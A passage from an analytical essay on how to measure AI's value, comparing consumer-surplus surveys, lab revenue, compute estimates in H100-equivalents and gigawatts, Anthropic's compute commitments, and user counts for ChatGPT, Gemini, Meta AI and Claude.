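The same calculation for July 2025 gives $116 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March came from additional users, because individual valuations fell slightly.

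Collis and Brynjolfsson had already published an estimate of $97 billion for 2024 in the Wall Street Journal. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes them comparing it with the main sellers' American revenue of roughly $7 billion. The later estimates are safer to use, because accounts of the survey behind the $97 billion conflict. In the slides for *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis derives it from an average of $98 in a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024. The 2026 paper dates the $98 average to July 2025, and describes the survey from late 2024 as a small one of 502 people whose median valuation was 52 cents.

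Even these estimates depend heavily on a minority of users. In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for $11.48 a month, less than a tenth of the $124.50 average. About 12% of respondents wouldn't give it up even for $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of that average, or nearly half. If all of them would also have refused $1,000, raising the cap to $1,000 would push the average above $180. If every user instead valued AI at the median, the national total would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, but nobody knows whether the people who refused $500 get thousands of dollars of use from AI each month or just disliked the question.

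Nobody had to go through with the deal, either, and it's unclear which way this biases the answers. Economists usually worry that people exaggerate when no money is at stake, but Collis reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the offer was real. The direction of a second bias is clearer. People tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and someone can turn down $500 without having $500 to spend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend their question as the proper one for a product people already use, but the answers are probably too high as an estimate of value delivered, which is the most that users would pay.

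### Spending that buys little

The argument that revenue is a floor on the value people receive assumes that buyers know what they are buying, and in 2026 some of the largest customers didn't. In the most extreme case, a company reportedly ran up a half-billion-dollar Claude bill in a month by accident. Some of that use was probably worthwhile, but nobody had decided that it was worth half a billion dollars. If the story is true and the month fell in the second quarter, the bill made up about 4% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

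Waste on a smaller scale is likely to be more common. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), a technology chief says that employees were using AI models to check the weather. Meta and Amazon encouraged AI use with internal leaderboards of tokens consumed, and according to Rogelberg's *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (2026), employees set bots to useless tasks to climb them. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, a Microsoft engineer admits to asking for prototypes of features that nobody will build, for fear of seeming to use too little AI. In each case the employee chooses how much to use and the employer pays, so the payment isn't evidence that anyone compared the benefit with the price.

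Companies do eventually notice wasteful AI spending. Meta and Amazon dropped the leaderboards. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. A cap that high suggests that Uber considers much of the use worthwhile. Anthropic's revenue run rate still kept rising through October, which would be surprising if most of the earlier spending had been wasted, though a good deal of it could have been.

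Surveys don't settle how much value companies get from AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Even a 5% saving could easily exceed what a company spends on AI, and some companies buy AI to increase sales rather than cut costs.

OpenAI's Sarah Friar has proposed that companies judge AI by "useful intelligence per dollar". They would count the important tasks it completes successfully, such as reviewing contracts, and divide the full cost, including retries and human checking, by that number. Axios points out that OpenAI benefits if customers stop looking at sticker prices, since its models are among the most expensive. Even so, Friar's measure is better than counting tokens, and a company that used it would at least know whether it was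 spending more or less than the value it received.

### Gains that come at someone else's expense

A sale can be worth its price to the buyer and still add little to the world. The translator in the earlier example pays $20 a month for an AI system she values at $100. She then switches to a rival's slightly better system, which she values at $105 and which also costs $20. The rival gains $20 a month in revenue and the old supplier loses the same amount, but the value she receives rises by only $5 a month.

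Adding up the whole industry's revenue removes this problem, because the two $20 changes cancel out. The problem is serious when people use one company's growth to measure progress. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a developer improves its model, rivals lose about $0.74 in profit for every extra $1 of value that buyers receive beyond what they pay. Buyers gain more than rivals lose, so on this evidence competition among developers creates value overall. The ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89 under other assumptions, and all of these estimates assume that rivals' strategies stay fixed.

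The amount customers would pay for AI can also reflect gains they make at other people's expense. Patel argues that users get far more out of AI than the labs do, and his main examples are Meta and the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast. Both companies would pay a great deal for the models, but some of a trading firm's profit is another trader's loss. Meta can use AI to make people spend 5% longer on its apps and sell more advertising, and whether those people are better off is debatable.

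Revenue and value delivered can both rise while net benefit falls, most clearly when AI use harms third parties. A fraudster who uses a $20 subscription to cheat a pensioner out of $2,000 adds $20 to revenue, and adds to value delivered too, since the fraudster might have paid hundreds for it. Data centres can impose a more diffuse cost by raising other people's electricity bills. In March 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and others signed a voluntary pledge to supply their own power and not draw on the public grid, according to BSIC, a student investment club. To the extent that they keep the pledge, the price of AI includes this cost, and revenue can reflect it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their surplus estimates leave out effects on others, along with addiction and the loss of expertise.

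### Whose dollars count

People's willingness to pay depends on how much money they have. If AI saves an hour for a lawyer who would pay $200 for it and an hour for a cleaner who would pay $15, the lawyer's hour adds about thirteen times as much to a total in dollars. Economists sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars. Under one common assumption, $10 means as much to someone who earns $20,000 a year as $100 does to someone who earns $200,000. Any choice of weights, including weighting all dollars equally, is an ethical judgment.

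Income differences seem to distort dollar valuations of AI only slightly among American users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how much people valued AI was weakly linked to their income and strongly linked to how often they used it. The distortion is larger between countries. Collis and colleagues found that valuations of ten popular digital goods rose by about 0.68% for every 1% increase in GDP per person. At that rate, users in a country ten times as rich value the goods at nearly five times as many dollars, even though the goods are worth about twice as much to the poorer users as a share of income. A global dollar total for AI would probably understate its value to people in poor countries in the same way.

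When the buyer is a company, the surplus goes first to its owners, who keep it as profit unless competition makes them pass it on through lower prices or higher wages. *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026) compares AI with the robots that replaced car workers and moved income from wages to shareholders, but gives the counterargument that workers can end up better off with a smaller share of a larger economy. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that large firms tend to capture the gains from a new technology first, while smaller ones face persistent cost pressure. Estimating how many people benefit therefore requires knowing how the surplus is divided as well as how large it is.

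### Is there a usable multiplier?

The evidence does not give a single number by which to multiply revenue to get value. The worked example gives multipliers from 1.5 to 10.5, depending only on the price. Collis and Brynjolfsson's 2024 figures put total value at $104 billion ($97 billion of surplus plus $7 billion of revenue), or about 15 times revenue. The March 2026 estimate implies a multiplier of about 13 if consumer revenue is $14.2 billion, but that revenue figure is a worldwide forecast for 2025, while the surplus is for the United States in 2026. A multiplier of 45 results from misapplying Nordhaus.

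A fixed multiplier also works only if value and revenue grow at about the same rate, and here they didn't. Estimated consumer surplus in the United States grew by 6% between March and July 2026, while the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled between the end of March and August. The two series cover different people, because the surveys asked American individuals and much of the revenue comes from businesses around the world. Applying a ratio from consumer surveys to a lab's total revenue ignores this difference. Multiplying the $105 billion by 13 would imply that the two labs' customers receive $1.4 trillion of value a year, an estimate based mostly on answers from people who weren't asked about corporate spending.

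Multiplying revenue by some factor to estimate the value people receive is defensible only for one product and one group of buyers, at a known price and date, when someone has measured the most those buyers would pay. In other cases, revenue from repeat customers, minus an allowance for waste, is a reasonable lower bound on the value delivered. Net benefit can be lower than this, because the harm from a sale can exceed the buyer's gain.

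## Measuring compute and what it can show

Compute is harder to inflate than revenue, because accounting choices can't change the number of chips in a data centre. But it's a less direct measure of what people gain, since a company can run a building full of chips for a year without serving any customers. Compute figures are most useful for comparing the resources the labs have, and inferring anything about users from them takes several uncertain steps.

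### Operations, chips, gigawatts and tokens

An operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A count of operations measures an amount of work, so it suits a training run, which begins and ends. Chips and gigawatts measure capacity, which is the rate at which a company can do work.

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can in theory perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. Gigawatts measure the electricity that the chips and the equipment around them can draw. The specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) make it possible to compare the two units:

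| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Power per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1,453 watts | About 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 watts | About 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 watts | About 1.2 million |

A gigawatt of GB200s can do about three quarters more arithmetic than a gigawatt of H100s, so power is an incomplete measure of compute. Arithmetic capacity is also an incomplete measure of what chips can do. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

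The size of a lab's chip fleet is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 operations on H100s that average 40% of their theoretical speed, or about 7.9 × 10^14 operations a second each. The run takes 35 million chip-hours, or 73 days on 20,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have used them all on one job, the same run would have taken about 20 hours.

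Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. Counting them measures use more directly than counting chips does, but a token in an answer to a user counts the same as a token that an agent writes to itself while looking for a file.

### How outsiders estimate a lab's compute

OpenAI, unusually, has published its capacity in gigawatts. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, then divides the capacity by the power each chip needs. The estimate of 1.74 million has a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI's figures cover. Epoch thinks there's a 10% chance that they include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the computing equipment.

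A lab's spending on rented computers gives a second estimate. Epoch used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024:

$3.58 billion a year ÷ ($1.95 an hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

For OpenAI, the spending method gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the figure from gigawatts. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

The evidence on other labs is weaker. The usual figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Perhaps much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or its chips were cheaper. Google DeepMind's compute is even harder to estimate because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the lab and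 everything else. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. This evidence is usually too imprecise to support a claim that one lab has 20% more compute than another.

### Ordered, installed and in use

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take two. So between a fifth and two fifths of the AI computing power sold by then may not yet have been in operation.

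The gap is this wide because sales are growing so quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a large part of the total is always very new. Orders are even further ahead. When OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts, it expected to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Installed chips can also sit idle. Friar acknowledges that OpenAI's capacity is sometimes ahead of its usage and sometimes behind it.

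World totals are also only a rough guide to how much compute the frontier labs use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest did other jobs, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. A boom in chip sales could therefore come partly from better advertising systems, which few people would count as progress toward AGI.

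### How much of it serves users

A lab uses compute to train the models it releases, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Only inference serves users directly, though the experiments may benefit them later if they work.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast that labs have typically used 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release, and 40% for inference. According to its share filing, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share that served customers at less than a third, which is below Patel's 40% for inference.

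The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one is a share of spending and the other is a share of chips. Friar says that OpenAI trains its best models on premium hardware and serves much of its high-volume work on cheaper machines. At a lab that does this, serving customers takes a smaller share of spending than of chips. The filing is better evidence about Anthropic than Patel's round numbers are. It also bears on whether Anthropic sells below cost, since the company took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers, or more than $5 for every dollar spent.

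How the split is changing is less certain. Patel thinks the share that goes to customers has been falling and will keep falling, which he says most people in the industry don't expect. He argues that Anthropic adds more compute every month but its revenue stopped accelerating, so more of the new machines must be going to research. That isn't conclusive, since revenue could also slow because customers cap their spending, as Uber did.

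Anthropic's compute spending fits Patel's view only loosely. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, or about 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. More research could explain the rise, but so could the high prices Anthropic paid for short-term compute that quarter.

Labs also run some inference for their own work rather than for customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had been doubling roughly every month. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding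 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute. If they did, outsiders could subtract the compute that models use for the lab's own work and see how much was left for everyone else.

### Does revenue follow compute?

Friar claims that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Her figures do fit together neatly, at least in gigawatts. The last two columns use Epoch's chip estimates:

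| End of year | Capacity | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | H100-equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | About 100,000 | About $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | About 384,000 | About $16,000 |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion | About 1.74 million | About $11,500 |

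OpenAI's newer chips do more computation per watt, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electric power in gigawatts and its revenue only tripled each year. Revenue per unit of computing power fell by more than 40% in two years. The 2023 chip estimate is rough, but it would have to be far too low for the decline to disappear. If the amount of computation OpenAI can do determined its sales, revenue per unit of computing power, shown in the last column, should have stayed steady.

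The steady values in the gigawatt column are also weak evidence, because three data points show only two changes. Any two quantities that triple every year have a constant ratio, even if they are unrelated. The 2023 capacity of 0.2 gigawatts is also rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so revenue per gigawatt that year was somewhere between $8 billion and $13 billion.

Even if the link is real, it could run either way, since scarce compute can limit sales and revenue pays for compute. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which is decent evidence of scarcity. But Friar also says that OpenAI has to commit to computing power years in advance and does so in stages, as it sees demand. If so, some of the capacity in the table exists because OpenAI correctly predicted its revenue. Better models could also have raised both compute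 and revenue by attracting investors and customers at the same time.

A better test would look for months when either compute or revenue departed from its trend. If a data centre opened late and sales dipped, that would support Friar's claim. OpenAI doesn't publish monthly capacity, but the autumn of 2026 seems to count against a strict version of the claim. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, in a year when it planned to spend $50 billion on compute, triple the 2025 amount. Unless it stopped adding capacity that autumn, its compute grew for at least a few months while its revenue did not.

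Anthropic is a clearer exception. It ended 2025 with a revenue run rate of $9 billion and perhaps 1.4 gigawatts of compute, or about $6 billion per gigawatt. Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI each to finish 2026 with a little over 5 gigawatts. If Anthropic had no more than 5 gigawatts by the end of October, its $81 billion run rate came to at least $16 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI would still be at about $10 billion per gigawatt if its revenue holds and it reaches 5 gigawatts. So a lab's revenue per gigawatt can grow to two and a half times its earlier level in ten months. Compute may limit how much a lab can sell, but how much customers will pay for each gigawatt's output depends on the models.

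### The same capability from less compute

A given amount of compute buys more capability each year, because researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. Effective compute adjusts for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. Someone who watched only the operations would see a 97% drop, though the model would be just as good. (Laws that use operations as a threshold have the same problem.)

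Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with a sixfold rise in algorithmic efficiency, this gives a thirtyfold rise in effective compute, with algorithms contributing slightly more than half on a logarithmic scale.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan says that public estimates have typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification on Twitter that this total includes reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. The largest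 training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used at most a fifth as much.

A commenter on backslashN's post notes that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Patel says the initial training of Claude Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. That is at most about 8 × 10^26 operations, assuming Epoch's average for Nvidia chips and the same 40% of theoretical speed as before. Either Mythos is one of the exceptions, or it used much less than Patel's upper limit.

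Kaplan's disclosure also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, including the sixfold one, because outsiders infer a model's efficiency from its capabilities and their estimate of the compute it used. If the model used half as much compute as they estimated, its algorithms were twice as efficient as they inferred. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year wouldn't change the growth rate, but if outsiders have overestimated it by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, progress has been faster than sixfold.

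Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits with how much of it is used for experiments. Researchers need chips to test ideas for better algorithms, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas, even if its final training runs stay small. This is probably the best argument for watching compute as a sign of future capabilities, although it applies to all the chips used for research rather than to any single model.

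Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is a more direct measure of capability than compute because it reflects the result of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. But pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its coding and scientific problem-solving.

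### From compute to finished work

Similar gains apply when a model serves users. The number of tasks it completes depends on three things:

tasks = chips × tokens per chip ÷ tokens per task

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips serving customers, and each handles 100 million tokens a day. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chips | Tokens per chip per day | Tokens per task | Total tokens per day | Tasks per day |
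|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 10 trillion | 1 billion |
| More efficient model | 100,000 | 300 million | 10,000 | 30 trillion | 3 billion |
| Customers switch to agents | 100,000 | 300 million | 100,000 | 30 trillion | 300 million |
| Lab buys more chips | 400,000 | 300 million | 100,000 | 120 trillion | 1.2 billion |

In the second row, a more efficient model triples the number of completed tasks without any added chips. Customers then switch from chatting to agents, which use ten times as many tokens per task, so the number of tasks falls by 90% while compute and tokens stay the same. By the last row, the lab has four times as many chips and handles twelve times as many tokens as it did at the start, but completes only 20% more tasks.

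The shift to agents is happening. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic says its agentic products use more computing power than its others, without saying how much more. Whether users are worse off in the third row depends on what the tasks are worth. Three hundred million repaired programs could easily be worth more than 3 billion answers about recipes. But if agents use ten times the tokens to do the same job slightly better, most of the growth in tokens is added cost. Distinguishing these cases requires more than a token count. It requires knowing how many jobs the agents finished and what customers would have paid for them, which labs don't publish.

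### Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure around it. It's tempting to set this beside the $81 billion run rate, but the commitments stretch to 2045, so that would compare about nineteen years of spending with one year of sales. EconoTimes gives the timing:

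| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $381 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 onwards, nearly all by 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Under existing contracts, the average for late 2027 to 2030 is about three times that. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support that higher spending, roughly two and a half times its October run rate. That is plausible given how fast revenue has grown, but growth would have to continue for some time.

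The commitments are a bet that it will. Under some of the contracts, Anthropic has to pay even if it uses less capacity than it ordered, while its own customers can leave at any time. Lenders and suppliers seem willing to make these deals for now. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute.

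A commitment this expensive is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than a forecast would be, because Anthropic loses money if it's wrong. Its expectations could still be mistaken. The commitments also may not reflect expected sales, since most of Anthropic's compute currently goes to research, and a lab that expected research to pay off eventually might order as much compute.

Anthropic might also be able to rent out chips it doesn't need. In 2026 xAI rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic for what may have been a large premium. Being able to rent out chips reduces Anthropic's risk if it alone falls behind and others still want them. It would help less if demand for AI as a whole disappoints, because every lab would be trying to rent out its spare chips at once.

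## Counting users and how much they use AI

Of the three measures, only user counts show how many people use AI. They include people who use a free chatbot every day but add no subscription revenue and hardly any compute use. But they don't reflect how much each person uses AI, so a student who asked one question last week counts the same as an engineer whose agents run all night.

### What counts as a user

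An active user is an account that took some minimum action within a day, a week or a month. A company can choose which period to report, and the choice changes the figure a lot. Suppose 100 people have an app, and 16 use it every day, 28 once a week and 56 once every four weeks. The app averages 22 daily users, 58 weekly users and 100 monthly users.

Services also differ in the minimum a person must do to count as a user. The weekly ChatGPT figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover people who sent a message in the previous seven days. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, require only a search. Google says they have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That figure presumably includes people who, like the article's writer, disdain Google's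 AI offerings.

Two other measures are common. Paid seats are licences that somebody has bought, and survey adoption is the share of people or firms that report using AI. All three can be wrong in either direction:

| Measure | Too high when | Too low when |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | One person has several accounts, scripts send the messages, or the AI comes built into search or office software | A family shares an account, or an agent works for days after one instruction |
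| Paid seats | Employers buy licences that nobody opens | Staff use free or private accounts for work |
| Survey adoption | The survey only reaches people who are online, or people want to seem up to date | People don't notice the AI in their software, or hide it from their employer |

The undercount from agents and other software is probably growing fastest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's API, which lets other companies' programs call its models directly, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. That was 40% more than three months earlier. Monthly users of the Gemini app rose by roughly 5% over about the same period. Not all of the API traffic comes from agents, but none of it appears in the app's user count.

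### The latest counts

OpenAI announced in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom pay (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, had 1 billion users. The closest equivalent for Claude is Sacra's count of customers, which covers buyers rather than active users.

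| Service | Count | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 1.2 billion users | Week | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion users | Month | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion users | Month | May 2025 |
| Claude | About 40 million customers | Twelve months | September 2026 |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than it looks, because its count is weekly and leaves out some people a monthly count like Gemini's would include. If Gemini's users behaved like the 100 people in the example, its 1 billion monthly users would include 580 million weekly users. Adding up the rows wouldn't give the number of people who use AI, because many people use more than one of these services.

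In search, the distinction between AI users and everyone else is disappearing. Pichai (2026), in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, describes Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot-style AI Mode as "one seamless search experience". If people come to use them that way, the number of people who use AI in search will equal the number who search.

ChatGPT's growth has been uneven. OpenAI missed its target of 1 billion users by early 2026 as competition grew, according to US media reports cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). It passed that number by the end of July. ChatGPT then gained 200 million weekly users in the two months to early November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, Adam Fry. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion that autumn while the user count rose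 by a fifth, which suggests that most of the new users paid little or nothing.

Counting business plans, the number of paying users rose by roughly 70%, from about 59 million in February to 100 million. The increase looks like a doubling if the February figure is taken as 50 million, but Faisal points out that this number left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts paying business users at more than 9 million. The share of weekly users who pay rose from about one in fifteen to one in twelve.

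### What surveys add

A survey of a representative sample can count people who have no account, whom a company misses when it counts its own accounts. It can also count each person once, however many chatbots they use. For example, the 115.3 million American users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' surplus estimate are a little over two fifths of the adult population.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found from nationally representative American surveys that nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but at work it had spread only as fast as the computer. Part of the reason for the faster overall adoption is surely that ChatGPT was free and ran on phones people already owned, whereas a computer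 in the 1980s cost a month's wages or more.

The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's growth with that of Facebook, which took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. Facebook was counting monthly users, so it took even longer to reach a billion weekly users, but far fewer people were online when it reached its first billion in 2012.

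Only 9% of the workers in the American surveys used AI every working day, and 23% had used it for work in the previous week. A similar gap shows up in a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gault (2026) describes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, only 20% of these young people used AI daily, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month, if at all. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used it daily, as did about 35% in Japan and Italy. (Gallup ran the surveys online, so they miss people without internet access, who are more common in some of these countries than in others.)

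Official business surveys measure AI adoption by firm. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI, and a firm counts as a user whether one employee uses it or all of them do. Suppose a town has one company with 10,000 employees and 99 shops with five each. If only the big company uses AI, 1% of firms use it, but that firm employs 95% of the workers. If only the shops use it, 99% of firms use it, but they employ 5% of the workers. A low share of firms is therefore compatible with very widespread use. An AI company's count of a billion accounts doesn't show whether this is happening, because it doesn't show where those people work.

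### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many people use AI, and depth is how much each of them uses it and for how demanding a purpose. A count of users measures only breadth, but comparing daily and monthly counts gives a hint about depth. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports that the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 and that its daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users had been about 400 million in May 2025, so they grew at most 2.4-fold over the same year. The share of monthly users who open the app on a given day must therefore have risen by at least a quarter.

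OpenAI measures depth of use more directly by following accounts over time. It took a 0.1% sample of adults' individual accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, and compared each account's messages in the latest 28 days with those in its first 28. After six months, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53 that a classifier can recognise. This is good evidence that ChatGPT is more than a novelty to the people who take it up, but weaker evidence that their habits deepened on their own, since OpenAI also released better models and new features in those months.

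Message counts are a crude measure of use because some messages require much more work than others. OpenAI has also compared people's use of what it calls "thinking capabilities", measured in reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer. The typical power user uses seven times as many of these tokens as the typical user. Among more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as many per person as the lagging ones. More reasoning usually means a harder question, but it can also mean that the model generated many tokens to reach a simple answer.

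### What people use it for

The largest published study of ChatGPT use is one that OpenAI carried out with academic economists and released in 2025 through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. OpenAI used software to sort anonymised conversations by topic. dig.watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, describe the topic analysis as covering over 1.1 million, and quote these shares:

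| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% |
| Seeking information | 24.4% |
| Writing | 23.9% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

OpenAI Signals, a more recent data series that runs to September 2026, sorts messages into "asking" for information, "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce or carry out something, and "expressing" a feeling or opinion. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Making and analysing images and other media is the fastest-growing use, and reached 7.8% of messages after a new image model came out in April.

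OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and leaves out company plans and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business and technical use, which brings in much of the revenue. Anthropic publishes its own series, the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches samples of Claude use to a US government list of occupational tasks. Claude's users are not typical of AI users either, so combining the two series wouldn't represent AI use as a whole.

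Shares of messages are also easy to confuse with shares of people. The Gallup study found that 33% of young people had used AI as a companion, while the figure for ChatGPT messages was 1.9%. The two studies cover different ages and products, but both figures could be right even if they covered the same ones. If every user sends 100 messages, and a third of users send six companion messages each while the rest send none, companion messages make up 2% of the total.

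None of these studies can show whether the answers were good. A request to draft a contract counts as "doing" even if the lawyer throws the draft away. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar thinks that counting seats and active users, as the software market did for years, is inadequate for AI. She advises companies to record whether each result was ready to use, needed correction or needed a person to finish the job. Similar records for a sample of ChatGPT users would be more useful than classifying more messages.

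### Revenue per user

Dividing revenue by users shows how differently two successful AI companies can work. OpenAI has an enormous consumer business, while Anthropic earns most of its money from large customers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, autumn 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion |
| Users or customers | 1.2 billion weekly users | About 40 million customers |
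| Revenue per head, per year | About $42 | About $2,000 |
| Revenue per head, per month | About $3.50 | About $170 |

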